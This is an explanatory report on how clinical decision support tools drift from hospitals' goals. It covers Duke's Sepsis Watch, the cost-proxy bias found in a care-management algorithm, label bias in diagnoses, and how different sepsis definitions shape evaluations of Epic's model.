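# How Deployed AI Tools Drift from What Institutions Need: Evidence from Clinical Decision Support

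## From a hospital's goal to working software

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. It dates back to the 1970s. The early systems were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other hospital software and were often used only in universities, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. Many systems now run inside the electronic health record, the program in which staff write notes, order drugs and read test results.

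In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI through their health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common. TechTarget reported in *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI* that 31.5% of hospitals were early adopters that year. Both figures probably understate current use, since *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a surge this year among physicians, many of whom use AI when making clinical decisions.

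A tool can work exactly as its makers designed it and still not achieve what the hospital wanted. Turning the hospital's goal into patient care takes a series of decisions by different people, and part of the goal can be lost at each one.

### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest tools apply fixed rules. For example, when a doctor orders a common antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the software checks a list of dangerous drug interactions and displays a warning about bleeding. A person wrote the list, and it is open for anyone to read. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes several rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One reminds staff to order a flu vaccine. Another appears when a clinician changes a heparin drip without ordering the matching clotting test. A third prompts doctors to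 prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to patients at risk, because state law requires doctors to offer it.

Other tools learn from stored data instead of following written rules, a distinction that *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* also makes. These tools usually produce a risk score. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used one since November 2018 for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and can kill quickly without treatment. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built the system, called Sepsis Watch. Every hour, the model takes in a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, and calculates a score between 0 and 1 without a written rule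 for which readings should give which score.

The newest systems use language models. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) type their notes as usual while a tool called AI Consult checks them in the background and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinical officer recalls a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool's prompt. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

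### One goal, followed to the patient

Suppose a hospital wants a tool to reduce deaths from sepsis. That reduction is its intended goal. Duke is a good example because its staff made most of the decisions themselves and wrote them down.

Frontline clinicians proposed the project in October 2015 and senior leaders backed it, hoping that earlier detection and better treatment would improve outcomes. Their more immediate worry was SEP-1, a measure used by the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. SEP-1 tracks how often hospitals complete a set "bundle" of sepsis care within three and six hours. Duke performed poorly on it, and the measure was moving towards public reporting. Leaders found that patients often received single items of the bundle but missed the follow-up items. The bundle is meant to save lives, but a hospital could complete many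 more bundles and save few extra people if the additional ones went to patients who would have recovered anyway.

A model cannot learn "fewer deaths" directly, so its developers have to pick a target variable, the recorded quantity that they train it to predict. Duke's team chose whether a patient would meet its criteria for sepsis within the next four hours, as *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* explains. This was sensible because clinicians need time to confirm the diagnosis and start treatment. But the target does not include whether the patient dies. It also does not reflect whether an alert would change anything, because a patient whose sepsis the staff have already noticed counts as much as one whose sepsis they are about to miss.

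Then somebody has to mark which past patients had sepsis, and the model learns from these marks, called the recorded labels. Health records contain no direct reading of sepsis, so Duke's clinicians agreed on a rule that aligned with SEP-1, with time windows and cut-offs for each item. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* gives the rule's three parts: at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, an order for a blood culture, and at least one sign of organ failure. Clinicians order a blood culture only if they suspect an infection, so a septic patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection goes into the training data as a patient without sepsis.

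Duke built its own model because its team found no validated one for adults arriving in an emergency department. Most hospitals leave this step to a vendor. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, 80% have models from their health record vendor, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, and half have some that they developed themselves. A hospital that buys a model also gets the vendor's target variable and labels, which it may never have discussed. The model will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including signs of what clinicians already suspect. Duke's inputs included antibiotic doses and whether anyone had measured blood lactate, which doctors often do when they are worried about sepsis.

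A score between 0 and 1 doesn't trigger any alerts until someone sets the alert threshold, the level above which staff are told about the patient. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, but raising it means staff hear about fewer of the patients who are really ill. The hospital, usually through a committee of clinicians and managers, should decide how many false alarms to accept for each early catch, because that is a judgement about staff time and patients' lives. In practice, the threshold may just be the vendor's default setting.

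Designers of decision support must decide who receives a message as well as how to word it. They often cite "five rights", meaning that a message needs suitable content, recipient, format, channel and timing. Duke's earlier alerts for deteriorating patients got some of these wrong and wore staff out without improving outcomes, so the new team sent nothing directly to the emergency department's doctors. Instead, nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch a list of patients on a tablet or phone. The nurses helped shape this tool. Its first version let users "snooze" a patient for 12 hours, which removed that patient from view; the second version dropped the feature and kept every patient visible.

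In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration also oversees software that counts as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains the four criteria a tool must meet to avoid being classed as one. It must not analyze medical images or signal patterns. It must work from ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a professional, and let that professional review the basis for them independently. A drug interaction warning can meet these criteria, but in the FDA's reading a sepsis alarm cannot, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision. Duke's team had worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, but a similar alarm would probably be classed as a device today. The boundary for generative AI is still changing, and hospitals were sending the agency proposals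 in October 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). None of the four criteria concerns whether patients do better, so a tool that meets them can be used in patient care without the FDA assessing its effect.

The clinician acts after the message arrives. At Duke, the nurse phones the emergency physician about every patient who has sepsis or a high risk of it. The physician reviews the case independently and must confirm it before the patient moves to the treatment list. The emergency staff then carry out the tests and treatment. A call can fail to change anything because the physician disagrees, is busy with someone sicker, or started antibiotics an hour ago. Unclear authority is another reason. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, points out that clinicians often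 have to check a score, acknowledge the alert and write down why they disagree. Where disagreeing takes more paperwork than complying, some will comply against their own judgement.

The last step is the patient's outcome, which nobody decides. Treatment saves a life only if the patient would otherwise have gone without it and it arrives in time to work. In studies of the Kenyan tool, clinicians made fewer errors, but their patients did not clearly do better. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Expert reviewers again preferred the diagnoses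 and treatment plans of the officers who had it, but treatment failed in 2.2% of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool but was also compatible with no effect. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does make a large benefit unlikely, at least with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in the trial, which newer models have since surpassed.

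### What the accuracy figures measure

Duke's clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. To see why, suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and a tool has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool raises an alert, here 18 of 30. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert, here 873 of 970.

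| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18 out of 115, or about 16%, so roughly five alerts in six are false even though the tool's specificity is 90%. Because the condition is rare, the 10% of the 970 healthy patients who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 60% of the 30 sick patients who are correctly flagged. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same tool would give 180 true alerts and 70 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 72%. A vendor's figure from an intensive care unit may therefore be a poor guide to how the tool will perform on an ordinary ward, where the condition is rarer.

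Suppose raising the threshold lowers sensitivity to 50% and increases specificity to 95%. The tool then produces 15 true alerts and about 49 false ones, so about 24% of alerts are correct. Staff have about half as many false alarms to deal with, but the tool misses three more sick patients. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is close to useless for choosing between such settings, because a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 97% of these patients.

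Research papers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the C-statistic. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 patients form 29,100 such pairs (30 times 970), and an AUROC of 0.80 means that, ties aside, the patient with the condition has the higher score in 80% of them. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold, so it doesn't show how many alerts a nurse will see in a shift. That is presumably why *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* also reported measures that simulate use on the ward.

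All of these figures compare the tool's output with the recorded label. If the label marks a missed case of sepsis as "no sepsis", a model that raises no alert for that patient is counted as correct.

### Wrong objective, wrong answer, or out of date

A tool has a misspecified objective when a target or rule built into it differs from the intended goal in ways that matter. Every target differs somewhat from its goal, but the difference matters when it changes which patients get attention, or what staff do for them, enough to make the goal harder to achieve.

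One way to find a gap between a tool's target and the hospital's goal is to ask whether the hospital would have what it wanted if the tool predicted its target perfectly. A model that forecast every patient's medical costs exactly could still be a poor guide to who is sickest. At Duke, a model that predicted the label perfectly would still miss septic patients for whom no one had ordered a blood culture. Finding out whether there are enough of these patients to matter would require data beyond the model's AUROC.

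Inaccuracy is different from a misspecified objective. An inaccurate tool has a reasonable target but often misses it, and more data or a better model may help. If the objective is misspecified, the same improvements only bring the tool closer to the wrong target. This section groups bugs with inaccuracy because a tool with faulty code can still have a reasonable target. Liu and colleagues describe an alert that advised insulin for emergency patients, which clinicians kept dismissing with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Investigators found that an error in its logic made it overlook some earlier doses.

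Other tools start well and get worse because the patients, treatments or record-keeping habits change. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) lists this "accuracy drift" among the risks that hospital boards should oversee. Duke's researchers looked for it before launch by training their model on records from 2014 and 2015 and testing it on patients from 2018. Such a check can show that a tool has become worse at predicting its label, but it can't detect a misspecified objective, which is usually present from the first day and can persist for years while the AUROC stays steady.

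A change in medical practice can also make a target a worse fit for the hospital's goal. If doctors began ordering blood cultures for nearly everyone with a fever, a label that depends on those orders would start to pick out a different group of patients. The target might then no longer be close enough to the hospital's goal, even though its definition and the code had not changed.

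## Predicting a proxy instead of the outcome that matters

Many US health systems use models that predict medical costs to help decide which patients get extra care. Cost is a proxy, a measurable substitute for how much care a person needs, which is hard to measure. Outsiders can rarely check how well this works because the companies that sell the models keep the details private. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used models, drawing on unusual access to its inputs, scores and target variable, along with records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

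### A care program that ranked patients by cost

The model picked candidates for "high-risk care management", a program that gives people with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The program is expensive, so health systems rely on software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

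The model used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It did not use race. At the academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the program automatically. Primary care doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

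The researchers studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. If the score is a fair guide to need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick on average. The test for this is an equation:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

R is the risk score, Y is an outcome, and each side of the equation is the average of Y among patients of one race with the same score. When the two sides are equal, the score is calibrated across the groups for that outcome. Y can be any outcome, and in this study, whether the score was calibrated depended on which one was used.

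The researchers compared both the health and the costs of Black and White patients with the same score. Their costs were similar. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. If anything, the model slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. A hospital that checked only how well the model predicted cost would have found little wrong.

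The groups differed much more in health. At the 97th percentile, where enrollment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This count included only diagnosed conditions, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

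To find out how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a program without the gap. They compared a White patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

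The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was. People often quote it as what a fair model would have achieved, but the swaps used data on patients' actual health during the forecast year, which no model would have had in advance.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Care for Black patients in the study cost more on average than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but Black patients also had more active chronic illnesses, 1.9 on average against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The difference was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

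As a simplified example, suppose each illness adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients at every level of illness. A correct forecast of $12,000 then fits White patients with 4 illnesses and Black patients with an average of 4.6. Both groups get the same score, although the Black patients are sicker. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because past claims already reflect who received less care.

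Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference in spending. The researchers point to other barriers that affect poorer patients more, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care. They also discuss discrimination and distrust of doctors, and cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Their own data cannot show how much each factor contributed.

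There were reasons to predict cost. The program exists partly to save money, and every insurance claim records a cost, so the data are easy to get. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But care management programs save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore a doubtful target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

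Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, said in the talk *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* that the immediate problem was the label. The algorithm had optimized the objective it was given, "but that's not our full objective". He attributed the choice of label to the habit in health care of using "utilization" (how much care someone receives) and "health" interchangeably.

### Training on a different target

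If the choice of target caused the problem, a different target should reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The targets were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They kept a third of the data out of training and tested the models on it. The table gives the share of costs and illness found among the patients in each model's top 3% of scores.

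| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target. The researchers describe the three as notably similar in performance, which seems a little generous, since the chronic conditions model's top group had about 40% more of the chronic illness than the cost model's. The models differed much more in which patients they selected. The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the cost model and the chronic conditions model, although a developer could have defended any of the three targets as sensible.

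Doctors made most of the decisions about enrollment, but they barely corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

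After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, whose staff repeated the work on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

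This is good evidence that changing the prediction target can repair much of the damage without a new kind of algorithm. However, the size of the improvement partly reflects the measure the teams used. They counted chronic conditions, and the new index included health, so some of the gap was likely to close. The result also came from stored data, not from a program that had enrolled patients using the new scores. The paper mentions releasing a better product only as a goal for a future version, so it doesn't show whether the vendor changed what it sold.

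Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they replicated this finding in other settings. In their work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, predicting the wrong target was by far the most common source of bias. Those organizations were not a random sample, so this reflects informed experience and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs. They also warn that staff may not know what their own software predicts. In their worked example, the head of a hospital team explains that a tool predicts "risk", but only the developer's promotional material shows that "risk" means next year's medical costs.

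### What a recorded stroke requires

A diagnosis is a less obvious proxy for health than cost, but it also depends on who gets care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) made this argument in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, two years before the cost study, using stroke as an example. They pointed out that health data measure both the outcome and the predictors imperfectly, so a model can reproduce or even magnify mistakes that people already make.

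For a stroke to appear in a hospital's data, the patient has to seek care, a doctor has to suspect a stroke and order tests, and someone has to enter the right code. Suppose that two people each have a 4% chance of a stroke. The first lives near a hospital and sees doctors often. If she had a stroke, she would have a 95% chance of seeking care, a 90% chance of then being tested, and a 95% chance of then being coded correctly. Her chance of a *recorded* stroke is 4% × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 3.2%. For the second person, the chances of seeking care and being tested are 70% and 60%, and the chance of correct coding is the same, so his chance of a recorded stroke is about 1.6%. A model that predicted recorded strokes perfectly would rate his risk at about half of hers, although their real risks are the same.

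*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) expresses the testing step as a formula:

recorded label = y × t

Here y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and t is 1 if a doctor tested for it and 0 if not. An untested patient therefore always counts as healthy. The chance of a positive label is the chance that a doctor tests the patient, multiplied by the chance that a tested patient of that kind is ill, so anything that predicts testing can raise the score. For example, a history of routine cancer screening might raise someone's predicted risk of stroke just because people who attend screening also tend to get other tests. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to scan would give more scans to people who were already likely to get them.

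In a working paper, *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that Florida hospitals were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients. Most of the difference arose because doctors tested Black patients less often. A model trained on the original diagnoses would have learned from many of the patients with missed strokes as if they had not had strokes. Philip and Ozkaya could count the missed strokes because later records often reveal that an earlier visit involved a stroke. Using later records could also improve the training labels, though it would still miss strokes in people who never came back.

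Another option is to train a model only on patients whom doctors tested, so that every label rests on a result. This works if tested and untested patients with similar records have similar risks, but they may not, because doctors see things that never enter the record, such as how ill someone looks. Mullainathan describes a heart attack model trained to predict a positive result on a stress test or catheterization, an examination of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, 1.8% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 52% in the highest tenth. To address the possible difference between tested and untested patients, the researchers also counted deaths and other serious events among untested patients in the next 30 days. They concluded that doctors were testing many people who didn't need it and missing others who did. Deaths are especially useful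 for this check because they usually enter the record whether or not a doctor suspected heart trouble.

### Judging whether a proxy is good enough

Cost and recorded strokes fail as proxies for a similar reason, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) describe in general terms in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Developers train a model to predict A, a variable in the data, but its users want to predict B. If A is a flawed measure of B, the model can reproduce racial bias and spread it to every place that uses the model.

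A proxy equals the outcome that matters plus some error, and the damage depends on the kind of error. Random error makes the model less precise, and more data will help. If the error follows a pattern that the inputs reveal, such as lower spending on people who live far from a clinic, the model learns that pattern too, and more data helps it learn the error.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that this form of bias is harder to detect than others. Bias in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, is easier to find. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* cites research in which they performed poorly in Black patients. Because they are designed to measure the right quantity, comparing their readings with true blood oxygen in each group exposes the problem. The same check on the cost model would have compared predicted cost with actual cost, and the model would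 have done well. Its fault can be detected only after someone specifies the ideal target.

Social scientists have long studied this problem as construct validity, or how well a recorded variable captures the concept it stands for. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of target in decision support as this kind of measurement problem. For the care program, the concept was health need. Cost correlated highly with illness, which is some evidence that it was a valid measure of need, but the relationship also has to hold within each group of patients the hospital compares.

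*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) formalizes this requirement. When a proxy results from the true outcome, as cost results from illness, it should not depend on group membership among people with the same true outcome. Equally sick Black and White patients should therefore have the same costs, and the $1,801 difference suggests that they do not. When this condition fails, making a model fairer by the proxy can make it less fair by the true outcome. Fitting a separate cost model for each racial group, for instance, would improve the cost forecasts but would not remove the mismatch between cost and need.

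Nobody can observe health need directly, so any test needs a second proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues show that a gap in the second proxy means there is a real gap in the true outcome, provided the proxy results from that outcome and is itself unbiased. They also show that finding no gap is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real one.

This matters for the 2019 study, which measured health mainly by counting diagnosed conditions. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, that count is biased too. But the error would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the true gap would be larger than the reported 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed Black patients in worse health, which makes it hard to dismiss the finding as a product of how doctors record diagnoses.

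Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding an input to a model trained on a biased proxy can make its predictions of the true outcome worse, contrary to the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. They recommend leaving an input out if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

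People without health insurance see doctors less, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. A model trained on diagnoses can therefore learn to associate being uninsured with good health. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) tests this on data that include people's true diabetes status. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse. A model that accounted for poor access to care did better than either version. Its success depends on correctly describing how access affects diagnosis, and a hospital would need outside evidence to do that.

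Developers sometimes overlook a better target because a doctor's judgment seems more objective. In an example from Mullainathan, doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, but these grades explain only about 10% of the variation in patients' pain. Black patients reported more pain than others, by 10.6 points on a standard score, and the difference was still 9.7 points among patients with the same X-ray grade. A model trained to predict the grades would miss whatever the grades leave out. The researchers instead trained a model to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays alone, and it found signals in the images that accounted for some of the difference the grades did not explain. Reported pain is also a proxy, since stress and poor access to pain relief affect it. But the X-rays were the model's only input, so it could predict pain only where pain correlated with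 something in the image.

More recent work treats these problems as widespread. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis and barriers to care among the causes of biased medical labels, and describes some measurement bias as inevitable. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review of generative AI in heart medicine, warns that the AI's training data may reflect access to care instead of the burden of disease. The concern is reasonable, but the warning does not establish how much such systems are affected. Besides unequal access, difficulties arise because doctors disagree about how to define some conditions, including sepsis, and because treatment can change an outcome before anyone records it.

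### Need and benefit

Even if a hospital could measure each patient's health need exactly, it might still give places in the program to the wrong people. The hospital wants the program to do as much good as possible, and the sickest patients are not always the ones who would benefit most.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating what the program would change for each of them, which is much harder than predicting who will be ill. Health systems avoid the harder problem by assuming that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, an economics lecture about the study, Autor (2025) calls this the "key assumption" because it turns a question about the effects of care into one of pure prediction.

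Suppose two patients are competing for one place in a care program. One has advanced heart failure and already sees a specialist every week. He has a 60% chance of a hospital stay in the next year, and the program would reduce it to 57%. The other has poorly controlled diabetes and struggles to manage her insulin. Her chance of a hospital stay is 30%, and the program's regular calls from a nurse would reduce it to 15%. Ranking patients by risk would give the place to the first patient, even with perfectly accurate predictions, although giving it to the second would prevent five times as many hospital stays on average.

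*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) sets out the problem in terms of benefit from the start:

maximize E[w × π(x)], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

In this formula, w is how much better off a person would be with the program, and x is what the hospital knows about that person. The rule π(x) equals 1 if the person gets a place and 0 if not, and α is the share of people for whom there is room. Risk does not appear in the formula. Ranking people by risk gives the best allocation only if the people above the cutoff would gain more than those below it, as they would if expected benefit rose with risk.

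For some decisions, it is fair to assume that the people at highest risk gain the most from help. In the heart attack example, Mullainathan notes that treatment cut deaths and lasting complications by about half in randomized trials. If treatment halves everyone's risk, the people at highest risk gain the most. Care management is a looser package of phone calls, appointments and coordination, and there is less reason to expect its effect to grow steadily with illness. Avoidable cost is probably a better target than total cost here, because it focuses on the events the program is supposed to prevent. But "avoidable" in this case means emergency visits and hospital stays, many of which would happen anyway.

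Better prediction from past records can't by itself show which patients the program would help. Each patient either joined the program or didn't, so no record contains both outcomes for the same person. A hospital would have to compare how similar patients fared with and without the program, ideally by assigning some of the places at random. The 2019 study did not make this comparison. It showed that the program's scores ranked healthier White patients above sicker Black patients, but not how much better the Black patients would have fared in the program.

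A hospital could also decide to put the sickest patients first, even if others would gain more, because it believes the sickest have the strongest claim to help. Health need would then be the right thing to measure, and cost would still be a poor proxy for it.

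## Sepsis prediction and the choice of definition

Nothing in a health record settles whether a patient had sepsis. The early signs are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it can be very hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Researchers and government agencies have therefore written rules that a computer can apply to the record afterwards to decide whether a patient counts as having had sepsis.

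Three definitions of sepsis are in common use, and they differ in which patients count as having it and when it began. This is one reason published AUROCs for the sepsis models of Epic, the health record company, range from 0.47 (no better than guessing) to 0.94.

### Three sets of rules

Most researchers and model developers use Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe how a computer applies it. The patient must have a suspected infection, meaning that staff cultured blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. The patient must also have organ dysfunction, defined as a rise of at least two points on the SOFA scale between 48 hours before and 24 hours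 after the suspected infection.

SEP-1, the Medicare measure that worried Duke's leaders, uses an older definition of sepsis from 1991, which experts revised in 2001. Medicare identifies patients retrospectively from the diagnosis codes on their records and then applies further criteria, as *TJU DART Phase II Pilot* (2023) explains. Researchers who compute SEP-1 from health records look for two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

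The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the third definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to count cases across the country. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction, so it leaves out many patients whose doctors started antibiotics as a precaution and soon stopped. It is now the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital deaths.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters (visits or stays) at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. "Time zero" in the table is the moment sepsis officially begins.

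| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research and model development | Judging the care hospitals give | Counting cases for public health |
| Time zero | Culture or antibiotics | Two signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Earliest qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
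| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

About two and a half times as many cases met Sepsis-3 as met SEP-1. The Sepsis-3 cases included 374 emergency visits that did not lead to admission, compared with 6 under the CDC's definition. Sepsis-3 patients were also less likely to die in hospital than patients who met either of the other definitions. These differences don't make Sepsis-3 wrong, because its designers wanted to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, and they accepted that some of those patients would not truly have sepsis.

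The definitions also affect each other through what staff do. *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality* (2020) lists the four parts of the SEP-1 bundle: a blood lactate test, a blood culture, broad-spectrum antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Sepsis-3 uses the culture and the antibiotics as its evidence of infection. A hospital that pressed its staff to complete more bundles could therefore record more Sepsis-3 cases without having more sick patients. Like Duke's label, Sepsis-3 leaves out septic patients for whom nobody ordered a culture, as Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge.

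### Epic's first model and the billing codes

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small to avoid fitting quirks in the training data. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested setting the threshold for alerting staff between 5 and 8.

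Epic defined sepsis for its prediction model by counting patients whom hospitals had billed for it, according to researcher Karandeep Singh in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh described the resulting target as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians", which excludes patients whose sepsis the doctors missed.

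In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021), Singh and his colleagues tested the model at their own hospital. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552, or 7%. They counted patients as septic if they met the CDC's criteria or had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

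At an alert threshold of six, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, 67% of all sepsis cases.

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. But the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, and the model would have missed even more cases at a higher threshold.

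Epic had a better point about the model's purpose. A spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* said that clinicians recognize many septic patients on their own, and that the model should find the harder cases early. By that standard, the model should be judged by the 183 septic patients it flagged who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic presented them as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of the septic patients. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to reach each one.

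Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset. A later evaluation at another hospital, cited by Dutta and colleagues, gives this some support. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But predicting billing codes well was of little use to a hospital that bought the model to save lives or improve its SEP-1 results.

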